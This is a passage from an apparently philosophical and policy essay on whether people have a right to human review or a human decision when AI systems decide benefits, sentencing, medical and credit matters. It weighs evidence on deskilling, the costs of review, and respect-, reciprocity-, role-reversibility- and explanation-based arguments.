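The best-known recent evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on a doctor's screen. Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced such a tool. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the tool was introduced to 22.4% afterward. Romańczyk suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025).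 But a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. The Association of American Medical Colleges says there is little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

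The Norwegian trial is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though the study included only six doctors. On current evidence, deskilling is a plausible risk, but its size is uncertain.

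The risk of losing skill is also a weak argument for reviewing every decision. If the Polish doctors lost skill, they did so even though they carried out every examination themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that people who must keep approving an agent's actions develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them preserve their skills.

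The benefits agency could do this with its random sample. Deciding 400 live applications a month unaided would give caseworkers about 33 hours of practice between them. Whether that is enough depends on how many caseworkers share it and how much work they would have to take over if the machine failed.

### Delay, expense and false reassurance

Approving 10,000 files takes about 830 hours. Four caseworkers would need just over five weeks, so an agency that received 10,000 applications a month would build up a backlog. Thousands of people would wait for money that the system could have paid immediately. Reviewing only refusals would avoid most of this delay, since payments would not have to wait for a caseworker.

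The staff could also put the 830 hours to better use, such as interviewing 500 people for an hour and forty minutes each. Automation has already saved work in medicine. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% compared with standard reading by two people. Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 participants. On this evidence, requiring two people to read each mammogram without AI would take more work and find fewer cancers.

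The promise of human review may also lead people to accept a machine they should have rejected. Suppose that caseworkers alone would wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 applicants and a proposed machine would wrongly refuse 1,200. The agency buys the machine because it expects reviewers to catch 60% of the mistakes, leaving 480 wrongful refusals. In practice they catch 10%, leaving 1,080. Without the promise of review, the agency would have kept its caseworkers and wrongly refused 280 fewer people.

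Green argues that this is a general problem. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors promote an algorithm, then point to human oversight when it is criticized or fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered concerns by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite admitting that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

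Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop" for implying safety without specifying what the person can see or change. They compare it to misleading environmental advertising.

Crootof and colleagues trace the mistake to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator adds a person to an automated system, hoping to combine the machine's consistency with the person's flexibility. But the result depends more on how the two work together than on what each does well alone, and the combination can equally well produce the worst of both. Slow and biased people can interfere with the machine, and the machine can make it harder for them to consider the individual case.

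A rule meant to prevent rubber-stamping can lead staff to override correct outputs. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the machine too often. If an agency responded by having its staff override 10% of outputs when only 5% were wrong, at least half of the overrides would be mistakes.

Green explains persuasively how human review can give false reassurance, but the evidence for how often this happens is less conclusive. In Green's examples, officials defend dubious systems by pointing to human review, but the examples don't establish how many of those systems the agencies would have rejected without it. If an agency would have automated anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may be better than none. The critique is strongest where a legislature or court allows a system only on the condition that humans review its decisions.

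### The case for a general rule

The comparison so far assumes that someone can tell where review does more good than harm, which a rule consequentialist may doubt. Agencies want the savings from automation, vendors want the sale, and neither suffers much from a wrongful refusal. If agencies and vendors tend to overrate their systems, a general requirement of human review could have better results than letting each agency decide, even if review does more harm than good at most agencies.

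In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies, human review adds 100 errors a year at each of 60 agencies and prevents 400 a year at each of the other 40. Requiring review everywhere therefore causes 6,000 avoidable errors a year. If each agency decides for itself, the 60 will drop review, but some of the other 40 may overestimate their automated systems and drop it too. If 30 of them do, this causes 12,000 avoidable errors a year, so requiring review everywhere is better. Letting agencies decide is better if only ten make this mistake, because the total is then 4,000. The two policies are equally good when 15 agencies make it.

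The argument therefore depends on how common overconfidence is, and nobody has a good estimate. The sepsis model and Detroit's facial recognition system show that institutions use poor tools, but these examples of failure are little evidence about the average agency.

Overconfidence also weakens the argument for the rule. An agency that overrates its machine may overrate its reviewers too, or comply by having someone click "approve". Review would then prevent far fewer than 400 errors at each of the 40 agencies, and the rule might encourage some of them to buy worse machines. To support the rule, a rule consequentialist has to show that outsiders can check whether agencies are really reviewing decisions.

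Critics of rule consequentialism have a more basic objection, that it amounts to rule worship. If the point of a rule is to produce good results, following it seems irrational where it plainly produces worse ones. The director of one of the 60 agencies could ask why applicants should suffer 100 extra errors a year because other agencies can't be trusted.

One reply is that every overconfident director would also call review harmful. A rule that lets agencies skip review when it is "plainly" harmful would exempt the 30 agencies that are wrong about this along with the 60 that are right. This is a good reason to disregard the director's opinion, but not independent evidence. If outside auditors re-examined hundreds of overrides at an agency and found that 70% were wrong, continuing to require review there would no longer protect anyone from overconfidence.

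Another reply is that rule consequentialists promise only the best rules, not the best result in each case. That makes their position consistent, but it is an unsatisfying answer for a qualified applicant whom the machine would have paid and a reviewer turned down.

A better response is to improve the rule. Legislators could require review unless an independent body has tested the system and its reviewers in live use, and could make each exemption expire after a year or whenever the system changes. If the body wrongly exempted five of the 40 agencies and wrongly refused exemptions to ten of the 60, there would be 3,000 avoidable errors, fewer than if legislators required review everywhere or left the choice to agencies. Green proposes a similar rule, but would require the agency, before it uses the system at all, to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can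 oversee it, and then to obtain public approval.

A rule can have exceptions without collapsing into case-by-case judgment, because rule consequentialists have a reason to limit them. Each exception makes the rule harder to learn and easier to abuse, so they should accept only exceptions that outsiders can verify.

### Whether a person must see every decision

These effects generally don't require a person to approve each decision. Checking random samples, allowing appeals, letting a supervisor halt a batch and having staff regularly practise without the system would secure most of them. Crootof and colleagues suggest that audits, performance standards and rights to contest decisions may sometimes serve a regulator's goals better than a human in the loop. If overconfident agencies would skip these measures too, the argument for a general rule supports requiring them as much as requiring human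 review of each decision.

Hearing appeals and checking some files would also take less time than approving every file. In the earlier example, 850 people appealed. Hearing their appeals would take 425 hours at half an hour each, and checking 400 files would take another 33. The total is a little over half of the 830 hours needed to approve every file, and each appeal would get six times as long as a routine approval.

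This alternative is weaker where mistakes are hard to discover or undo. A bail court cannot check whether its detentions were necessary, and an appeal comes too late for a family that has already lost its home. The agency has an outcome-based reason to involve a person in every such decision if there are few enough for someone to spend hours on each and that person can find information the system lacks.

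## Respect and equality between the person who judges and the person judged

An applicant whom the machine correctly refuses has no grounds to complain about the outcome. If the refusal still wrongs them, the wrong must lie in how the agency treated them while reaching the decision.

In a lecture abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, the philosopher Linda Eggert identifies three possible grounds for a right to a human decision. They are human dignity, the wish for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and the idea that such a right is part of certain democratic values and helps people to exercise them. Dignity and democratic equality both concern how the person who judges relates to the person judged, so neither depends on error rates.

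### Bearing the moral weight

Huq set dignity aside because the word means too little without a fuller theory. The philosopher Christine Susienka offers part of such a theory in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). Her argument is about people such as judges and doctors, whose roles already give them duties towards the people they decide about.

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which means giving proper weight, in deciding how to treat someone, to the fact that they are a person.
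2. When a decision could change the course of someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to bear its weight. That agent must endorse the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for them.
3. Judges owe this to their defendants, and doctors to their patients, because of the relationship between them.
4. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
5. Therefore, a judge or doctor who hands such a decision to an AI system denies the person recognition respect, even if the system decides correctly.

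The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the idea of recognition respect in 1977. People are owed this respect simply because they are persons, so a judge owes it even to a defendant they think very little of.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose two defendants each receive the correct sentence of twelve years, one from a judge who considered the case and chose the sentence, the other from a clerk reading a machine's output off a screen. On Susienka's view, the second defendant has still missed something, because nobody faced what twelve years would do to this person and decided to impose it. This concern is separate from knowing whom to blame for a mistake, since both sentences are correct. Susienka adds that a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold", and that we would have reason to worry about a judge who was unmoved by one.

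Susienka supports the fourth premise by pointing out that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotions and a human body, and do not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. They may be agents in the thin sense that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that this amounts to taking moral responsibility. Giving everyone the same machine judge would not solve the problem, because even though people would be treated alike, none of them would have a judge who recognised them as an equal.

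Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people as members of a statistical group, and writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This is too strong, because a doctor who knows that a drug harms one in ten patients like this one knows something important about this patient's treatment. The complaint also fits older risk scores better than language models, which can read a person's whole file and respond to its details. But her argument does not depend on this complaint, because she holds that even a machine that considered every detail would be unable to bear the weight of the decision.

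The argument requires much more than a human in the loop. Susienka doubts that officials with the power to override decisions would often use it, and thinks that even a person who signs a decision may remain too distant from it. Random samples and the power to halt a batch secure many of the wider benefits of oversight, but they would do nothing to meet this requirement. Appeals would provide a human decision only for people who ask for one. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas takes a similar position in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, where he defends primarily a right to have a person make the decision, not a right to appeal a machine's decision.

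Susienka also considers how handing over decisions affects the people who do it. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person standing in court has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. If a machine imposes the sentence, that occasion disappears, and over time people may lose the habit of asking and the ability to act on the answer.

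Susienka frames this argument in terms of the decision-makers' own dignity, but much of it is outcome-based because it depends on whether automation weakens people's abilities and their engagement with public life. The evidence for that effect is thin. She cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, but that may reflect distrust of politicians more than any effect of automation. Under this argument, defendants also have no special complaint about being judged by a machine. A society could maintain its judges' skills by having them decide half of all cases, and the defendants in the other half would have no more reason to object than anyone else.

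### Reciprocity

Tasioulas's account in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) depends less on what the judge feels. He argues that people rightly care about procedures as well as outcomes, and that how much the procedure matters varies with the decision. Someone who may have cancer wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to mind whether a person or a machine makes it. But in criminal sentencing, using a robot judge would appear to sacrifice a kind of reciprocity between fellow citizens, even if it were less biased and more consistent than a human one.

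In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas describes reciprocity as a relationship in which citizens consult the law in deciding what to do, and officials consult the same law in deciding how to respond. At a trial, the parties argue that their conduct was lawful, and the judge's reasons can show that the judge took those arguments into account. Everyone involved exercises the same capacity to step back, weigh reasons and commit to a conclusion. Tasioulas holds that a machine could not take part in this relationship because, even if its decisions matched the law perfectly, it would not be committed to following the law.

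Tasioulas illustrates the point with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor hurries between patients, prescribing by trial and error without listening or explaining. The free doctor discusses the illness with the patient, learns from the conversation and treats only with consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a system trained on a vast amount of data. The comparison fits a risk score, but the slave doctor is human, so the passage equally describes what is wrong with a bad official. A language model that asks questions and explains its advice looks, at least from outside, more like the free doctor. Tasioulas would have to object that such a model only appears to take part in the conversation.

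The appearance of being heard might be enough for some people. The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard. If only that feeling mattered, a convincing enough machine could supply it, and researchers could measure how well it did. Tasioulas and Susienka need the stronger claim that it matters whether somebody actually listened.

Some defendants seem to agree. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders' preference reflects an awareness of something valuable, while Huq suspected that such a preference was a matter of taste. Dhami's account doesn't settle which of them is right, since offenders may also hope that a person will be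 easier to persuade.

Tasioulas says that reciprocity can lose much or even all of its value where decisions systematically depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. He does not treat it as decisive, and says that whether to use a machine has to be decided separately for each proposal.

### What a hurried official adds

One objection is that real officials fall well short of these descriptions. A caseworker who spends five minutes on each of 10,000 files is unlikely to think much about what a refusal will mean for the person concerned, and so are the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, whose hearings were just as short. If recognition respect requires someone to bear the weight of the decision, many people already go without it even when no machine is involved.

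Officials with plenty of time can also fail to see the person in front of them. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, van Grunsven observes that people's "moral visibility" is unequal; for example, non-autistic people have difficulties in perceiving autistic people. An autistic defendant may express remorse in a way that an attentive judge does not recognise. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge and does not want to stop them from having one, so a person could waive the right to a human judge.

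Tasioulas replies that human judgment has value because it could at least realise these ideals, which makes it reasonable to hope that it will. That possibility is of little use to an applicant whose caseworker has five minutes, but it does let the applicant demand to be heard, and the agency can give its staff time to listen. If the agency does not intend to do so, the respect argument gives little reason to prefer its caseworkers to an accurate machine.

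An agency that took the argument seriously would therefore give more attention to fewer decisions. If caseworkers spent the 830 hours that approving every file would take on the 1,500 refusals alone, each refusal would get 33 minutes, enough for a conversation. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid that follows a rule of this kind. The system ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". But if the aid runs out halfway down the queue, the households at the bottom get nothing, even though no person or machine has rejected them. A person would need to look at the end of the queue as well as the beginning.

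Rigid rules pose a harder problem for Susienka's argument than hurried officials do. Suppose a statute sets a minimum sentence of ten years, and the judge thinks that is far too long for this defendant. The judge may understand what the sentence will do, but cannot honestly endorse it. If recognition respect requires endorsement, mandatory sentences like this one violate it. If it requires only that someone face what the decision will do to the defendant and deliver it in person, a judge could also do that with a sentence chosen by a machine.

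A defender could answer that legislators chose the ten-year sentence and took responsibility for it, whereas nobody chose the sentence that a machine trained on old cases produces. That distinction is fair, but it gives no reason to reject simple software that applies the statute exactly as written. Susienka might instead accept that mandatory sentences are disrespectful, since she puts so much weight on judges questioning the law. Her conclusion would then apply not only to AI but to every fixed rule that decides a grave matter. This looks like an example of Eggert's warning that a right to a human decision "may give us considerably more than we bargained for".

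Tasioulas avoids the difficulty. In his view, a judge who follows a rule exercises rational autonomy just as much as one who departs from it, so reciprocity doesn't require discretion.

### Role-reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) concede that the usual defence of human judgment, that people catch machines' errors, will "wear thin as technology evolves". They propose a defence based on democratic equality, which would hold even if machines became better in every measurable way. They argue that those who judge should be open to judgment by the same process, a condition they call role-reversibility. This gives the judge a sense of "there but for the grace of god". It also makes the judgment an act of self-rule, because members of a community apply to one of their own a process that any of them might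 face.

If some people could condemn others through a process they could never face themselves, they would be rulers rather than fellow citizens. No court can try a machine or take away its liberty, so a machine that passes judgment is in the position of such a ruler, even if it is accurate and its designers meant well. This argument does not depend on whether anyone feels respect.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors are members of the public who live under the same law they apply, so a juror could later be on trial with today's defendant on the jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this possible exchange of roles explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim that it is why juries arose. Their argument gives some support to an intuition that Huq noticed but did not count as an argument.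 A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, extends the idea to agency directors and commissioners, who share a "common humanity" with the people whose cases they decide.

Whether human judges are "open to judgment" depends on what the phrase means. A wealthy judge could in principle be charged with shoplifting or apply for housing benefit, but both are very unlikely. If the formal possibility is enough, the judge qualifies, but it is hard to see why so remote a possibility would make the judge think "there but for the grace of god". If there has to be a realistic chance, many human judges don't qualify, and neither do machines.

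On the second reading, role-reversibility supports juries more strongly than it supports judges. Suppose that 30% of a city's residents live in heavily policed districts. A randomly drawn jury of twelve would include nobody from those districts only about 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²). Real jury selection is not perfectly random, but a single judge with a comfortable salary cannot provide comparable representation.

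In immigration cases, a judge who is a citizen cannot even formally trade places with the person judged, because a state generally cannot deport its own citizens and they have no reason to seek asylum from it. Tasioulas cites a study of randomly allocated American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. If role-reversibility is a reason to object to a machine deciding these cases, it is also a reason to object to the human judges.

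For the benefits agency, role-reversibility gives almost the opposite result from recognition respect. Caseworkers grow old and can lose their jobs, so they may well need a pension or other benefits themselves. They therefore satisfy role-reversibility even if they spend ten seconds on each file. Rigid rules do not violate it either, provided that the people who make and apply them are also subject to them.

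### Whether the ideal serves other ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when judges are human, but denies that it must remain necessary when AI judges replace them. He regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and argues that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. When a technology changes the facts, it may become possible to achieve the purpose of a formal requirement without meeting the requirement itself, so the two need to be examined separately.

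A ban on accepting gifts is essential for human judges but pointless for a machine that has no use for gifts. Role-reversibility might similarly be needed only for human judges if its purpose is, for example, to restrain cruelty. People who might one day face a punishment have a reason to keep it humane. A machine has no such reason, but it also holds no grudges and has no career to advance by being harsh, and legislators could limit the sentences it may impose.

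The reply works against any version of the argument that values role-reversibility for its effects. It is less clear whether it works against Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because they present role-reversibility as a reason to keep human judges even if machines produce better results in every respect. For them, judgment by people who could themselves be judged is part of self-government. Rule by a benevolent dictator would not be democracy even if the laws were excellent, and they can argue similarly that judgment by an excellent machine would not be self-government.

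Afrouzi's side could also look for self-government elsewhere, among the legislators who adopt a sentencing machine. If they publish its rules and are subject to its sentences themselves, they remain exposed to the power they exercise through it. Citizens would then be ruling themselves through a machine, much as they now do through a statute. This seems right where elected people control what the machine does. It fails where a company in another country trained the machine and nobody subject to its decisions settled how it weighs different considerations.

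Afrouzi's later article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), argues against AI judges on the different ground that their outputs do not rest on the right sort of reasons.

### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, because someone who could have been in the defendant's place is more likely to impose less than the defendant is due. They hold that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that mercy cannot be automated "even in principle".

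Whether that is true depends on what counts as mercy. The philosophical paper *Mercy* opens with the case of Jones, a woman serving a life sentence for a non-violent drug offence. In 2015 President Obama reduced her sentence to the 16 years she had already served because he thought the punishment did not fit the crime, and over the next two years he gave clemency to thousands of others. If the law is too harsh towards a whole class of offenders, someone can write a rule that corrects this, and a machine can apply it. Tasioulas also points out that legal rules can include mercy, as when sentencing guidelines allow leniency for offenders who repent.

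But Jones arguably got what she deserved, which makes her release an act of justice. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, describes mercy as undeserved by definition and not fully explainable by legal rules. On that definition, a machine that shortened a sentence because a rule required it would not be showing mercy. Nor would a machine that shortened sentences at random, since it would not be acting out of concern for anyone. Automating mercy therefore seems impossible almost by definition, though the summary claims only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

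Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether courts should be merciful at all. Tasioulas notes that Kant considered mercy towards offenders, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice. *Mercy in Context* reports that the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy called it a vice, and that the legal scholar Dan Markel thought it undermined "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who also start from reciprocity. If two people commit the same robbery and a merciful judge takes two years off one sentence, the other robber can object that this violates democratic equality. Mercy also has prominent defenders, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff, but an argument for human judges that relies on mercy is open to the same objections.

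Tasioulas considers mercy an important value but, like Huq, thinks nobody has a right to it. A state therefore has a reason to keep someone who can show mercy, but a defendant who doesn't receive it has not been wronged. Because mercy only reduces a burden, the state could preserve it by letting a machine set the maximum sentence and giving a judge the power to lower it.

To show mercy, the judge would need to know the facts that might justify it. *A quality of mercy is not…* (2025) examines a healthcare AI project in which early decisions about what the system would represent excluded important ethical considerations from its design. Similarly, if a sentencing system recorded only the offence and the defendant's previous convictions, a judge reviewing its output would not learn that the defendant was caring for a dying parent.

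### If machines became moral agents

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say their objection to robot jurors and judges would no longer apply once the legal system has robot defendants. This is partly a joke, but it follows from their argument. Making a machine liable to be switched off would not be enough unless being switched off were a loss to the machine in something like the way that prison is a loss to a person. Better performance at legal tasks does not show that a machine can suffer such a loss.

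Susienka also asks whether people should hand their responsibilities to an AI system that lacks the obligations they have to one another, even if it could bear the moral weight of a decision. This argument is less convincing for judges and doctors, because their special duties come with the job. Even a stranger acquires a judge's duties on appointment. If a machine were a moral agent, it is not obvious why appointing it would not give it the same duties. It would still lack shared vulnerability with people, but Susienka's argument would then be very close to role-reversibility.

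Tasioulas's argument would only partly apply to a machine that could weigh reasons and commit itself to the law. Such a machine would be capable of the reciprocity that he thinks possible between any two rational people, but it would have to become a member of a political community to take part in the narrower kind he describes between fellow members. On each of these views, then, "a right to a human decision" is shorthand for a right to a decision by a moral agent, or by an equal. The difference would matter in practice today only if some existing system already qualified, which all of these writers deny.

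### Which decisions the arguments cover

None of these arguments covers every automated decision. The table applies each one to five decisions that a public body or hospital might automate. Some entries extend the arguments to cases their authors do not discuss.

| Decision | Bearing the moral weight | Reciprocity | Role-reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes, most clearly with a jury |
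| Refusal of life-saving treatment | Yes | If an official is applying public rules | If an official is applying public rules |
| Refusal of a benefit | Only if the stakes are very high | Yes, but with less weight | Yes |
| Reading a scan for cancer | No, but it covers the choice of treatment | No | No |
| Payment to an eligible applicant | No | Barely | Barely |

Prison is the only case on which all three clearly agree. Susienka expects the protected decisions to be those about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. She sets autonomous weapons aside because the people who use them often have to act quickly and have no existing relationship with those they target. Tasioulas, by contrast, argues that even people who are neither liberals nor democrats could find it appalling to leave decisions about prison or killing on the battlefield to an AI system.

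Susienka mentions patients denied coverage for life-saving treatment, so the argument clearly applies to refusing someone that treatment. A doctor could rely on a machine for the diagnosis and the odds of survival, as long as the doctor then made the decision and told the patient. Mercy has no obvious place here, because it means sparing people something they deserve, and nobody deserves to go without treatment.

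Benefits decisions are the hardest to classify. Refusing a supplement of a few pounds a week hardly requires a person to bear the moral weight of the decision, but refusing a disabled person the money they live on might. The equality arguments do not depend on the stakes in the same way, because even a small refusal exercises public power over a citizen, so they would support some role for a person in all 1,500 refusals. Eggert suggests that broader principles of justice may often achieve what people want from the individual right better than the right itself can. That seems plausible for small refusals, since an applicant in a system that is run fairly, under rules that fellow citizens made and also live under, already has much of what the equality arguments require.

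The three arguments largely do not apply to private credit. A bank that declines a loan is not applying the community's law to one of its members, and its staff do not have a doctor's duty of care towards the applicant, so someone who objects to a machine correctly refusing them a mortgage needs a different argument.

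## Someone who can give reasons and be held responsible

A bank that correctly refuses someone a mortgage may still owe them an answer. The applicant might want to know why the bank refused, what they could do about it and who is responsible for the decision. Someone is answerable for a decision if other people can demand reasons from them and hold them responsible for it. A computer can print the reasons for a refusal, but nobody can hold it responsible, and a manager can take responsibility for the refusal without knowing the reasons.

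### What explanations are for

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules, so he can't contest the verdict and couldn't have avoided punishment by following the rules. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which includes telling decision-makers about your interests, getting mistakes corrected, and planning around the rules, such as by clearing a debt before applying for a mortgage.

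The argument runs as follows.

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque rules and systems threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Providing explanations does not cost too much.
5. Therefore, people subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

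The first premise can apply to private companies. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that people can hardly go without. Credit is plausibly such a good in a society where most people need to borrow to buy a home.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to defend the third premise against the objection that evidence of unfairness is enough. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of the score. To challenge a decision, they need to know what rule the employer applied and why the employer thought it appropriate.

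Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation. People who want to plan also need a causal explanation, which tells them what generally helps someone meet the rule. A bank might say that it refuses people whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, because such borrowers default more often. It might add that borrowers who clear short-term debts first usually find repayments easier to manage.

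Neither explanation describes what went on inside the machine, or inside a loan officer's head. Vredenburgh thinks people seldom need such a description to correct mistakes, and gives the example of an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they claimed benefits. Averaging gives $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would conclude that they had been earning while they claimed, an error that anyone who knows the method can see.

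The fourth premise depends on keeping explanations this general. Tailoring them to each person would be expensive, so Vredenburgh proposes high-level descriptions of the rules, with free help from experts in using them. But a simple description of a complicated model will sometimes be false. If it were accurate for 90% of an agency's 1,500 refusals, the other 150 people would receive the wrong reason and might waste months trying to satisfy a rule that hadn't caused their refusal.

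Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An explanation does seem unnecessary for applicants who receive their money. An automated check confused Catherine Taylor with someone else, and she needed a corrected record more than an account of the agency's rules. But she could not ask anyone to correct the record until she knew which one the agency had used. The objection is compatible with a narrower right to know the facts and the rule behind an unfavourable decision.

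Vredenburgh's argument is rule-based because it holds that an arrangement must be justifiable to each person, even if it produces the largest total benefit. But it does not favour human decision-makers. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms. A machine that follows published rules could respect that right better than a caseworker who refuses people on a hunch.

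### Considering the individual case

People may have a claim about how someone reaches a decision, as well as a claim to an explanation afterwards. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, some concerning evidence and others concerning how to act on it. Using an automated system can violate these duties. Grant and colleagues treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems, but not as grounds for a complete ban.

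The duties concerning evidence require decision-makers to be accurate, to consider the available evidence and to exclude evidence that is morally wrong to use. Suppose a lender's model ignores a letter correcting an applicant's credit record, or infers the applicant's religion from their shopping and counts it against them. Refusing the loan might still be correct because the applicant earns too little, but the lender has not considered the application properly. If the model is opaque, the lender may be unable to tell whether it has considered an application properly.

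A more plausible version of the demand to be judged as an individual is that a decision-maker must use the relevant information about a person that it has or could easily obtain. The Australian system failed that test, because payslips would have shown what people earned in each fortnight. As Huq argued, the demand can't be to avoid generalisations.

Better information usually makes decisions more accurate, so there is also an outcome-based case for individual consideration. The two justifications lead to different conclusions when considering more information doesn't help. If applicants could attach a letter, but the letters misled caseworkers as often as they informed them, someone concerned only with accuracy would stop reading them. Someone who believes in a duty of consideration would look for a better way to read them. That might mean assigning them to a person with more time or to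 a language model, which can read 10,000 letters without getting tired. The duty concerns what the decision-maker must take into account, so showing that a human must do the reading requires a further argument.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman argues that there are both outcome-based and procedural reasons to want explanations. The outcome-based reason is that people need explanations to know when to follow a system and how to correct it. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, but those who saw its answers were right only 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than those who worked without it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. An explanation might have shown them when to accept the AI's answer instead.

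The evidence that explanations help is mixed. Buijsman concedes that the most commonly tested kinds, such as lists of the factors that influenced an output, have done little to improve people's decisions. Explanations designed to make an answer easier to check have worked better in a few studies. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it just as much after its accuracy fell. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

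Explanations also help people correct a system over time. Anyone could guess why Tesla's self-driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but most faults are harder to explain. An applicant who accepts the facts in their file but thinks the agency drew the wrong conclusion cannot argue the point without knowing how the agency reasoned.

The procedural argument draws on Vredenburgh and others who appeal to autonomy and democratic legitimacy. People who cannot understand or challenge an institution's power over them lose some control of their lives, even if the institution treats them well. If the institution published its system's aims and error rates, people could object to the system as a whole, but they would not know what happened in their own case.

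Buijsman accepts that agencies can use opaque systems as long as the decisions can be explained, which careful design can make possible. One experimental system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not determine whether the patient has the condition. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by pointing to the test results. A health insurer uses AI to approve claims with high scores and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help, so an employee can explain every refusal to the customer.

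If the benefits agency copied the insurer, the machine would send caseworkers the 1,500 applications that it refuses in the earlier example, 500 of them wrongly. If caseworkers got 20% of these wrong, they would make 300 errors instead of 500. The new arrangement makes fewer errors as long as they get less than a third wrong. But caseworkers might refuse too readily, because they would know that the machine would otherwise have refused every file they saw. The agency could make this less obvious by mixing in some files that the machine would have approved.

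The proposal works less well in other cases. If an AI chooses which tests a patient has, the tests it leaves out affect the diagnosis. The doctor can explain what the results mean, but perhaps not why nobody tested for a different disease.

Buijsman also acknowledges a limit to the outcome-based argument. If an opaque system still produces better results after allowing for misplaced trust and uncorrected mistakes, only the procedural argument supports replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

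### Whether judges explain their own decisions

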